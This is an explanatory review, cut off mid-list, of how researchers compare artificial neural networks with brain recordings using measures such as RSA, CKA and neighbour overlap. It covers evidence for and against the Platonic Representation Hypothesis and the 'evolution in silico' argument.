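# Shared representations in artificial networks and brains, and the "evolution in silico" argument

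## What a representation is and how a network is compared with a brain

Artificial neural networks are computer programs, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that learn a task from examples. Networks with different designs, goals and training data often come to process the same inputs in similar ways. The activity inside some of them also predicts activity in the brains of people or monkeys who see the same pictures or read the same sentences. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning disagree about what this resemblance means. Some see it as a sign that all capable systems arrive at much the same picture of the world. Others want to use it to study what shaped the brain. Nobody can rerun evolution with one condition changed, but researchers can train networks under different conditions and see which conditions produce brain-like properties. This is the "evolution in silico" argument.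 The two ideas are in tension, because if every capable network ends up alike whatever its conditions, comparing networks cannot show which condition shaped the brain. Both ideas also depend on first comparing networks with brains numerically.

### Networks and recordings

A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule (such as turning negative sums into zero) and passes the result on. Most designs arrange the units in layers. Pixel values enter at the bottom, and the top layer produces an answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand object names. The architecture determines which connections exist. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and every patch passes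 through the same set of filters. Engineers borrowed this arrangement from findings about the visual cortex.

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve an objective, a quantity the designer picks, such as accuracy at naming objects or predicting the next word. The usual algorithm, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) note in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that ResNet-50, a popular image network, has over 23 million adjustable parameters, and that even eight units with on-or-off connections allow more than 18 quintillion wiring patterns. Nobody chooses such weights by hand, so researchers have to find out by experiment what happens inside a trained network, much as they do with a brain. A constraint is anything that limits or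 shapes what a system learns, including its objective, data and architecture, and in an animal also its senses, wiring and energy budget.

When a trained network processes a picture, each unit in a layer takes a value, and the list of those values is the layer's activity pattern. Brain areas have activity patterns too. A representation is an activity pattern considered for the information it carries. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as "linearly readable information", meaning whatever a weighted sum of the activities can recover. This excludes some of the information a pattern carries. For example, the eye's light receptors carry all the visual information a person has about a face, but no weighted sum of their signals would reliably identify whose face it is.

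Brains are harder to observe than software. Electrodes in the tissue record the firing of single neurons or small clusters with millisecond timing, but only at the sites they touch. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the whole brain, but slowly. It measures small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which pools a great many neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the skull with fine timing but locates their source only roughly. Raugel and colleagues used both fMRI and MEG, which are non-invasive. They read the fMRI response 5.5 seconds after a picture appeared, whereas in MEG the resemblance between brain and network began to rise at about 70 milliseconds.

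Much of the work concerns the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in primates. It runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular place and angle. In IT, population activity makes object categories easy to read out even when position, size and pose change greatly. V4's responses are intermediate between those of V1 and IT. Researchers had decent predictive models of V1 well before they had any for V4 or IT.

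### The measures

Suppose a network and a brain have responded to the same *n* images. Let *X* be a table with one row per image and one column per network unit, and *Y* a table with the same rows and one column per neuron or voxel.

The encoding score rests on prediction. The analyst takes part of the images and looks for a table of weights *W* that turns network activity into brain activity:

$$\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

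The first term is the prediction error. The second, which makes this "ridge" regression, penalises large weights and so discourages the fit from chasing noise. The score for each neuron or voxel is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on images left out of the fitting:

$$r_j = \mathrm{corr}(X_{\text{test}}\,w_j,\; y_{\text{test},j})$$

The regression must be tested on images held back from the fit, because a layer can have more units than there are images, and an unpenalised fit can then reproduce almost any set of responses. The score measures only how well the network predicts the brain area, so the network can carry a great deal of information that the brain area lacks without lowering the score, since the regression can give that information no weight. Because each prediction blends many units, the score is also little evidence that any single unit resembles any single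 neuron. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) set out which changes leave each similarity measure unaffected. For ordinary regression, any reversible linear mixing of the predicting units makes no difference. A ridge penalty weakens this somewhat, because it favours directions in which the network's activity varies a lot.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without the fitted map. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it as a way round a correspondence problem: nobody knows which unit of a model should go with which neuron or voxel. So the analyst first compares images with one another inside each system, and only then compares the systems. A common choice of distance between images *i* and *j* is one minus the correlation of their activity patterns:

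$$D^X_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

All the distances together form a dissimilarity matrix, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' matrices, counting each pair of images once:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\; \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

In a model's responses to three pictures, the distance between dog and cat might be 1, between dog and car 4, and between cat and car 5. In a brain area, the same distances might be 2, 6 and 7. The correlation between (1, 4, 5) and (2, 6, 7) is about 0.999, and a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is exactly 1. Neither calculation uses information about single units or how the distances arise. If distances are measured in a straight line, the model's three numbers could come from one unit that responds 0 to the cat, 1 to the dog and 5 to the car, or from two units that respond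 (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4) to the same pictures. RSA cannot tell these two codes apart. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes this as giving up detail in exchange for a view of the whole. It recommends rank correlations for most purposes, because a recording may distort distances while keeping their order.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities among inputs, but it works with products of activity patterns instead of distances. After subtracting each unit's average, the linear version is

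$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the double bars with subscript F stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two systems' tables of image-to-image similarity, read as long lists of numbers. Rotating the whole pattern of activity, or multiplying all of it by one constant, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching a single direction does not. If a system has two uncorrelated units of equal variability and someone multiplies one of them by ten, the CKA between the old and new versions drops to about 0.71, although plain regression can predict each version perfectly from the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves the general point that even exact linear agreement need not produce a high raw CKA.

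Whether that sensitivity is a virtue depends on the question. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it is, because networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree on their largest directions of variation, and a measure that discards scale throws this agreement away. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) takes the opposite course after CKA showed only a weak trend, and asks for less. Its measure, neighbour overlap (or mutual *k*-nearest neighbours), finds each input's *k* closest neighbours in both systems and takes the share in common, averaged over inputs:

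$$m(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_X(i) \cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here *S*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of input *i*. The paper's reasoning is that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. The calculation leaves out the order of the neighbours and all distances. In the example with the dog, the cat and the car, the overlap for *k* = 1 is 1, and it would still be 1 if the car were a thousand times farther away, as long as the car remained closer to the dog than to the cat. The overlap means little without knowing *k* and the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that overlap must approach 1 as *k* approaches the size of the collection. In a collection of *n* items, two unrelated systems will share about *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours by chance, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

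Scores against brains also need a yardstick of their own, because the same picture never evokes quite the same recorded response twice. Raugel and colleagues found that the encoding score of DINOv3, a large vision network trained without labels, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, averaged over voxels, and reached 0.45 in the best voxel. Whether 0.45 is good depends on the noise ceiling, the highest score that any model could reach given the unreliability of the data. Analysts commonly report the fraction of explainable variance,

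$$\text{explained fraction} = \frac{r^2}{r^2_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

so a correlation of 0.45 would amount to 81% under a ceiling of 0.5, but only 25% under a ceiling of 0.9. For RSA, Nili and colleagues bracket the ceiling from two sides. Correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the group average gives an upper bound, since the average already contains that person's data; leaving the person out of the average gives a lower one. A model that reaches a low ceiling has passed a weak test, and the remedy is better recordings.

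Papers now often report several measures. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), for example, uses a noise-corrected encoding score for its main results and repeats the analysis with RSA and CKA. The measures can give conflicting results, and *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that there is no external criterion for what counts as a good similarity score.

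### Four levels of match

Two systems share a similarity structure if they find the same pairs of inputs alike and the same pairs different. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap all measure this, some more strictly than others. Sharing individual features is a stronger condition, because a unit or direction in one system must respond to the same things as a unit or direction in the other. The one-unit and two-unit codes for the dog, the cat and the car have identical similarity structure but different units.

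An algorithm is the sequence of steps a system takes to reach an answer. One pupil may multiply 17 by 23 as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 3, and another as 20² minus 3². Both get 391, and comparing their answers to a thousand such problems would show no difference between them. Causal organisation, finally, is which parts drive which. If two systems share it, damage to corresponding parts should do corresponding harm. A unit that responds to an object doesn't necessarily help the system identify it. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, gives an example in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* Her team found units in an image network that fired only for certain objects. A neuroscientist who recorded such a cell in a monkey might well have called it an object detector, but when the team traced the flow of information,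 they found that these units played no part in the network's ability to identify objects.

A mechanism usually means a system's parts and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output, so it includes both the algorithm and the causal organisation. The standard scores do not measure this. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) observes that RSA and CKA were never meant to show that two circuits are equivalent, though whether a high score can still be evidence for a shared mechanism is disputed. Success at the same task does not guarantee even the weakest kind of match. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks on three simple tasks and found that their representations still clustered by architecture under CKA. A claim of universality, that systems built and trained differently arrive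 at the same representations, therefore means little unless it specifies the level at which they match.

### The results of 2014

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reported the finding that set off the modern field. The researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 of two macaques while the animals viewed 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. The images showed rendered objects from eight categories, including faces, chairs and boats, at widely varying positions, sizes and angles. The backgrounds were chosen at random so that they gave no clue to the object.

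The team then generated thousands of small convolutional networks, one to three layers deep. Fifty-seven settings defined each network's design, including the bounds within which its filter weights were randomly drawn. The researchers drew 2,016 networks at random, found another 2,043 by searching for settings that gave good accuracy on the eight categories, and found 1,876 more by searching directly for good prediction of IT. For each network, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the category from the network's output, and how much of the median IT site's response to new images that output could predict.

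A network's accuracy correlated with how well it predicted IT, at 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for accuracy, although the search for accuracy had used no neural data. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as the networks selected to predict it, but the networks selected to predict IT were less accurate than those selected for accuracy. Accuracy correlated with IT prediction much more strongly than any single design setting did.

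To maximise accuracy, Yamins and colleagues next selected a larger, four-layer network using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. This network recognised objects about as well as a classifier applied to the monkeys' IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the strongest control. Only the linear weights of the encoding score were fitted to neural data.

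IT neurons are themselves partly categorical, so the team tested whether category labels alone could predict their responses as well as the network did. A hypothetical observer with perfect access to the labels predicted IT above chance but clearly worse than the network, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The network had therefore captured something about IT beyond the labels, and its intermediate stage had come to resemble V4, an intermediate stage of the brain's visual system, though nobody had trained it to do so. Nancy Kanwisher, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT, later told The Transmitter that this degree of similarity "so did not have to be".

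Later that year, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, reached a compatible result using RSA, without first fitting a map from model units to brain responses. They compared 37 model representations with human fMRI and monkey cell recordings for a set of 96 images. They scored each comparison with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two matrices put a pair of distances in the same order. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs came closest to human IT. Its score rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.24 in the seventh, then fell to 0.13 in the output layer, which holds the category scores. A combination of 27 older or more weakly trained models reached 0.17. The noise ceiling lay between 0.26 and 0.48, so the deep network fell just short. Its score reached 0.38,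 within that range, only after they added category-separating features and reweighted the layers to fit the IT data.

Across 35 of the representations, similarity to IT again correlated with accuracy at telling animate from inanimate things, at 0.75 for humans and 0.68 for monkeys. Part of this correlation could be trivial, because IT groups images by category and any representation that does the same will classify well. But it persisted, at 0.45 and 0.67, when the analysis included only distances within the animate and within the inanimate images. The title's contrast between supervised and unsupervised models has weaker support. The one strongly supervised network was also deeper than most of the other models and had seen far more pictures, so its results can't be attributed to the labels alone.

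Earlier work had tried to describe V4 and IT neurons by the shapes they prefer. Yamins and colleagues instead proposed to explain IT as the product of an evolutionary and developmental process that selected for recognition, and V4 as selected to support IT. All their candidate networks shared a layered, convolutional design, however, and they concluded that performance and architecture had worked together. Later evidence made it harder to tell which of the two mattered. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that a range of architectures explained human IT equally well once trained and fitted to the brain data. If such different networks all come to resemble the same stretch of cortex, it could be because engineers trained them on the task that evolution selected the cortex for, or because there are few ways for any system to process the visual world well.

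## The view that capable systems converge on one representation of the world

The idea that there are few good ways to represent the world is older than today's large models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Convergent Learning*, trained copies of one image network from different random starting weights and searched for units in one copy that behaved like units in another. Some features appeared reliably across copies and others did not. Often a small group of units in one network represented the same features as a small group in another, even though the individual units did not match.

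Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher cuts two trained networks in the middle and joins the lower layers of the first, *f*, to the upper layers of the second, *g*:

$$F = g_m \circ \cdots \circ g_{k+1} \circ h \circ f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1$$

The input enters at the right of the formula. The joining layer *h* is a linear map plus a constant, and it is the only part being trained. If the hybrid *F* performs well, the lower half of *f* provides the information the upper half of *g* uses, after at most a simple conversion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT, recounts the main results. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to one trained on pictures of places. The hybrid worked well, and early layers were more interchangeable than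 late ones. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that networks trained without labels align closely with networks trained with them. They described an "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark about happy families, in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way.

In *On the universality of neural codes in vision*, Guth and Ménard found that networks trained on different image collections also end up with similar summary statistics in their weights, which they took as evidence of a universal code for natural images. But all these networks processed images, and most were closely related. Huh and colleagues extended the claim to networks that share no type of input.

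### Pictures and captions

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that a photograph and a sentence are two projections of one underlying reality, and that training on either recovers a statistical model of that reality. It is named after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all good networks might agree on something that has little to do with the world's structure. It also predicts that the agreement should grow as models get larger and train on more varied data and tasks.

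To test it, the team took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the pictures through vision networks and the captions through language models, then measured neighbour overlap with *k* = 10, which is how many of the ten pictures closest to a given picture have captions among the ten closest to its caption. For each pair of models, they compared the layers of one with the layers of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision networks also overlapped more with language models. CLIP, which is trained to match pictures to captions, scored higher than networks trained on pictures alone, but lost some of that advantage when engineers retrained it to name objects.

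The scores were still low, peaking at about 0.16, so even the best-matched pairs shared fewer than two of ten neighbours. That is well above the 1% expected by chance for a single pair of layers, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining. Part of the gap comes from the captions, which contain less information than the pictures. When the team had a language model condense detailed descriptions to various lengths, the longer versions matched the pictures better. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recalibrates such scores for network size and finds that mainly the local neighbourhoods remain in common.

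In a second experiment, the researchers sorted 78 vision models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance in the set. Models that solved many tasks had similar neighbourhoods, while models that solved few differed from the capable ones and from one another. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks that shared a design and a type of training objective but differed in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Capability in this set therefore probably goes together with training on realistic images, and the trend can't cleanly separate the two.

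### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose that several pressures together push networks toward the same representation. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer can serve a hundred tasks than ten, and predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a great many tasks. A small network may also be unable to express the best representation and have to settle for an approximation, which can differ from one small network to the next. But greater capacity alone could work against convergence, because a very large network also has room for countless odd ways of fitting the same data. The proposal therefore also depends on a preference for simple solutions, which deep networks seem to have even when nobody builds it in. Huh and colleagues conjecture that this preference gets stronger as networks grow.

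A small solvable case supports the last part of the argument. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses deep networks without the nonlinear step, embedded in a larger network. After standard training, two such networks can have layers that match exactly up to a rotation, even if they differ in depth, width and data. Most of the weight settings that minimise the error lack this property, so in this model the agreement comes from the training procedure and is not guaranteed by success at the task. If the same holds for realistic networks, their convergence with one another is weaker evidence about brains, since nobody has shown that brains learn by that procedure.

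Another theoretical account, *When Representations Align*, depends less on a network's exact design. It treats the mappings from input to representation and from representation to output as arbitrary smooth functions. This is meant to describe networks so large and flexible that their architecture hardly restricts what they can represent, and it would explain why quite different designs learn in similar ways. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count such recurring representations as one of five lines of evidence that a mathematical theory of learning is taking shape.

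None of this specifies what the common representation would be. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, which they derive for an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A learner sees pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others are random, and the learner has to tell which are which. This is contrastive learning, a common way to train networks without labels. The best possible answer depends on how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If the learner bases its answer on the inner product of the two representations (multiply them unit by unit and add up), then after perfect training

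$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where *P*(*x<sub>a</sub>*, *x<sub>b</sub>*) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of *a* and *b*, and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. Suppose knives make up 1% of all observations and forks another 1%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, 0.01% of nearby pairs would be a knife and then a fork. If the true figure is 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm about 3.9. Unrelated things get 0, and things that rarely meet get a negative number.

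The step from one type of input to two is short. Assume that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. Replacing pictures with sentences then only renames the events. All the frequencies stay as they were, so

$$\langle f_{\text{img}}(x_a), f_{\text{img}}(x_b)\rangle - c_{\text{img}} = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_a), f_{\text{text}}(y_b)\rangle - c_{\text{text}}$$

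and a vision network and a language model end up with the same similarity structure, though not necessarily the same units.

The assumptions are strong. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and some sentences have no corresponding picture, such as the paper's example, "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper suggests that in practice agreement rises only up to a ceiling set by the information the two inputs share and by each model's capacity. A less obvious assumption is that the world is "smooth" enough for a set of vectors to produce the required table of inner products, since some tables are impossible to produce. The paper's proof covers a narrow case, in which no two different events occur together more often than chance and all such pairs occur together at nearly the same rate. Knives and forks break this condition because they occur together more often than chance. The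 condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the formula may well hold more widely, though the proof doesn't show this.

The researchers ran a small check on real data using colour. They counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in photographs and used the pointwise mutual information to arrange the colours in space. They also arranged 20 colours by the distances between their names in two language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. In this case, the statistics of pixels and of text produced similar results, though colour is a simple domain with only three perceptual dimensions.

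A more recent proposal makes the common part smaller. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models agree about which attributes an object has, and write a model's representation of an input *X* as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

*Z*(*X*) is a list of zeros and ones recording the object's attributes, such as whether it is edible, round or alive, and it is the same for every model. The other terms vary between models. *M* gives the strength of each attribute (the circled dot means entry-by-entry multiplication), *A* assigns each attribute a direction in the network's activity, and *η* is noise. On these assumptions, an object's close neighbours, which share many of its attributes, will be largely the same in two good models, while the distances between unlike things can differ. That would explain why neighbour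 overlap shows a trend where CKA shows little.

Evidence for the idea comes from sparse features, which are extracted from a model's raw activity and of which only a few are active for any input. These features often agree better across pictures and text than the raw activity does. If the noise term comes from seeing too few examples, models should also agree more about common words than about rare ones, and they do. Their disagreement scales roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected for an estimate from a limited sample.

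### Translation without a dictionary

If two models have the same geometry, it should be possible to convert one's representations into the other's without being told which items correspond. Similarly, someone could line up two unlabelled maps of a country's towns, drawn at different angles, if the towns form an irregular enough pattern. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a passage. They call the idea the strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is stronger than the original hypothesis because the common structure must be recoverable from unpaired data, but narrower because it covers only models trained with the same objective on the same type of input.

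Their method, vec2vec, learns a converter for each model into a common space and another out of it. Training uses embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other. A second network learns to distinguish converted embeddings from genuine ones, and the converter improves until the second network can't. Converted embeddings could pass this test even if passages about cooking landed where the target model puts passages about law, so training adds further requirements. An embedding converted to the other model's space and back must end up where it started, and passages that were close together must stay close. Removing either requirement in a test on one pair of models reduced accuracy to zero.

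To test the translations, the team checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings to each translated one came from the same passage. Between models built on different underlying networks, it did in 82% to 100% of cases, while untranslated embeddings almost never matched. Three of the models were built on the same network, BERT. For pairs of these, the untranslated embeddings already matched in at least 99% of cases, so the high scores for those pairs are little evidence of universality.

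The converters were less reliable on material unlike their training data, which consisted of questions and Wikipedia passages. They did well on most pairs of models when tested on tweets, but on hospital records their accuracy between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% when translating into and out of CLIP's embeddings, which reflect pictures as well as text. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs. These failures don't refute the hypothesis, because a better search might succeed. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound. The successes are harder to explain away, since a converter trained without matched examples can hardly create a correspondence between thousands of passages that the two geometries don't already contain.

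One of the team then joined two neuroscientists to try the same thing with people. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people who each saw up to 10,000 photographs, most of them unique to that person. For each person, the researchers trained an encoder to give the same output, or embedding, each time a photograph was repeated, which filters out much of the noise. They then tried to align each person's embeddings with another's, using only photographs that only one of the two had seen. They allowed only rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between embeddings unchanged. The procedure clusters each person's embeddings, matches the clusters by their distances from one another, and refines the resulting rotation step by step.

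The team tested this on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. After combining the pairwise rotations into a single common space, they could use one person's response to find the right photograph among another person's responses 82% of the time, against 0.2% by chance. The correct photograph ranked 2.11 on average. Alignment using matched photographs did only slightly better, at 89% and an average rank of 1.64. The common space also retained information about the raw recordings. When the team predicted a person's voxels from someone else's embeddings, the correlation was about 81% of that obtained with the person's own.

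This is good evidence that people who have seen different pictures organise them similarly. It is weaker evidence that different kinds of systems do so, because the eight brains share the same anatomy and a similar evolutionary history, and were all processed by the same type of encoder. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated the encoder's contribution from the brain's. They also tried to match four networks to the human embeddings, using matched images. Mappings close to a rotation found the right photograph at most 29% of the time, and more flexible ones reached 51%. So the networks contain much of the relevant information, but two people's brains arrange it more similarly than a network and a brain do.

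*Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) also found a limit to agreement across types of input. It traced two routes through the cortex along which people's responses to scenes change in similar ways, one for scene structure and the other for living things and social content. The successive layers of vision networks matched this organisation, but those of language models did not.

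### Universal dimensions and the visual cortex

Average similarity scores don't show which parts of a network resemble a brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, took networks apart to find out. They broke the activity of each layer into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation ordered from largest to smallest, and gave each one two scores:

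$$U_d = \operatorname{median}_m\, r_{d,m} \qquad\qquad B_d = \operatorname{mean}_s\, r_{d,s}$$

*U*, the universality of dimension *d*, measures how well the activity of another network *m* predicts that dimension on new images, taking the median over all the other networks in the set. *B*, its brain similarity, measures how well the fMRI responses of person *s* predict it, averaged over eight people who saw the same 872 photographs. Predicting the network from the brain reverses the direction of the usual encoding score, so a dimension that the brain lacks gets a low score.

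The researchers examined over 200,000 dimensions. One set of networks differed only in their random starting weights, another (19 networks) in architecture, and a third (nine networks) in training task, including solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting rotated images. In all three sets, most dimensions were peculiar to one network and absent from the brain. A small minority were highly universal, and these were the ones that brain responses predicted well. If a particular architecture or task had contributed to the resemblance, one would expect some dimensions to score high on brain similarity and low on universality, but there were almost none.

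Large components are easier to predict from any source, so some of this relationship could be an artefact of size. Controlling for a component's rank reduced the correlation between the two scores by about half, from 0.61–0.68 to 0.29–0.40. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because photographs have regular statistics, but these dimensions resembled the brain much less.

In the 2024 preprint of *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten most universal dimensions, then to five. Similarity to the visual cortex, measured by RSA, barely fell, and for the trained networks it rose slightly. The universal dimensions of late layers captured more than brightness and edges. A two-dimensional map built from the 100 most universal ones grouped pictures into people, animals, food and sports, and its distances correlated at 0.35 with the similarity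 of the pictures' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

Visual cortex itself has more than ten dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that information about natural scenes is spread over thousands of dimensions of cortical activity, in a pattern that people share well beyond the largest few. A few dimensions can still largely determine an RSA score, because RSA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. The networks in each set that Chen and Bonner compared had learned from the same images, although a preliminary comparison of four networks trained on different types of picture, including one trained only on faces, gave similar results. Networks and brains might therefore agree only where they share constraints, such as photographs of the same world.

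Still, the finding is a problem for the "evolution in silico" argument, because the part of a network that resembles visual cortex appears to be the part that nearly every network acquires.

To address the same question, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, selected in advance some sentences and pictures that a group of networks represented similarly, and others that they represented differently. The networks matched brains more closely on the stimuli they represented similarly, in both language and vision. Selecting stimuli this way is a more direct test than a correlation across existing dimensions. However, the stimuli on which networks agree may be easier to represent in some simpler way.

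These comparisons don't show whether single neurons and units respond to the same things, a question on which Li and colleagues had found patchy agreement. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, asked whether the tuning of individual neurons is arbitrary or favours certain axes. They found that both brains and networks favour certain axes, in hearing as well as in vision, and that the networks' axes line up with the brain's, so the two agree on features as well as on similarity structure.

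*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks develop units selective for faces or food, as brains do, even though neither matters to the networks. This casts doubt on the idea that brains have such cells because faces and food matter to people. The paper proposes that the selectivity comes from the nonlinear rule each unit applies to its own input. Rotating a layer's activity before that rule is applied changes what the next layer receives, so some choices of axis may work better than others.

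### What 162 vision models have in common

The largest survey so far also looks at what the common dimensions contain. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran 22,248 photographs through 162 vision models. The pictures show 1,854 kinds of object, twelve of each. For each model, the researchers took the layer before the output and computed a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of pictures. They then approximated the resulting table *S* by a much smaller one:

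$$S \approx W W^{\top}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

*W* has a row for each picture and a column for each of the model's 50 dimensions. Because no entry can be negative, dimensions can only add to each other, which tends to make them easy to interpret. One dimension might have high values for animals and values near zero for everything else.

The team matched each dimension to a partner in every other model and averaged the squared cosine between them, after correcting for chance agreement. Across all 8,100 dimensions, this universality score ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model gave an agreement of only about 0.84, so the top score was 64% of what was achievable. Most models had at least one dimension in the most universal quarter and at least one in the least universal quarter. The ranking of models changed little when the researchers switched to pictures of objects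 in cluttered rooms.

People then looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and said what, if anything, united them. Raters saw nothing recognisable 78% of the time for the least universal dimensions, but only 4% of the time for the most universal. For 80% of the most universal, they saw a common object or concept, sometimes together with a common look. A calculation without human raters gave a similar result. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object, whereas in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between pictures of the same kind of object. The dimensions these models share mostly represent what things are, and less often how they look.

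The universal dimensions were also more brain-like. Models with higher average universality better predicted recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Both correlations held after controlling for how strongly each model sorts pictures by category. Within models, where guessing would predict 33% of people's choices, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% and the other half 37%, a reliable but modest difference. Extra training to match human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models, making them more like other models.

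A result from Mahner and colleagues limits this view. They removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's table of similarities. A dimension's importance by this measure had practically no correlation with its universality (0.01). The dimensions peculiar to a model shape its similarity structure as much as the universal ones do. So even if capable vision models share concepts, a large part of how each one arranges its pictures is specific to that model.

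The survey also gives some reason to doubt that competence drives convergence. Universality was unrelated to model size or, among the 101 models with an ImageNet score, to accuracy. Huh and colleagues had found that capable models clustered together, but they measured neighbour overlap and included many models trained on synthetic images. Perhaps competence matters only up to a level that nearly all 162 models had passed.

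Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Architecture made no significant difference among 64 models trained on the same task, and neither did a larger set of training images in a comparison between two groups of six models. But some of the other null results come from very small groups. One involved nine models that had learned from pictures, from pictures matched to captions, or from both, and the estimated effect was large but not significant. The clearest exception is a group of 25 networks with identical architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Their universality was low overall and depended heavily on the task. It was highest in networks trained to recognise objects or scenes, lower in those trained on three-dimensional and geometric tasks, and lowest in those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing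 noise.

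## The view that retraining networks can show why brains work as they do

The training task made a large difference to the 25 otherwise identical networks that Mahner and colleagues compared. The "evolution in silico" argument depends on differences of this kind, because it uses the training of a network as a stand-in for the evolution and learning that shaped a brain. It has four premises:

1. Some properties of a brain exist because evolution and individual learning adapted it to a task in a particular environment.
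2. Nobody can rerun evolution with a different problem to solve, but researchers can retrain a network.
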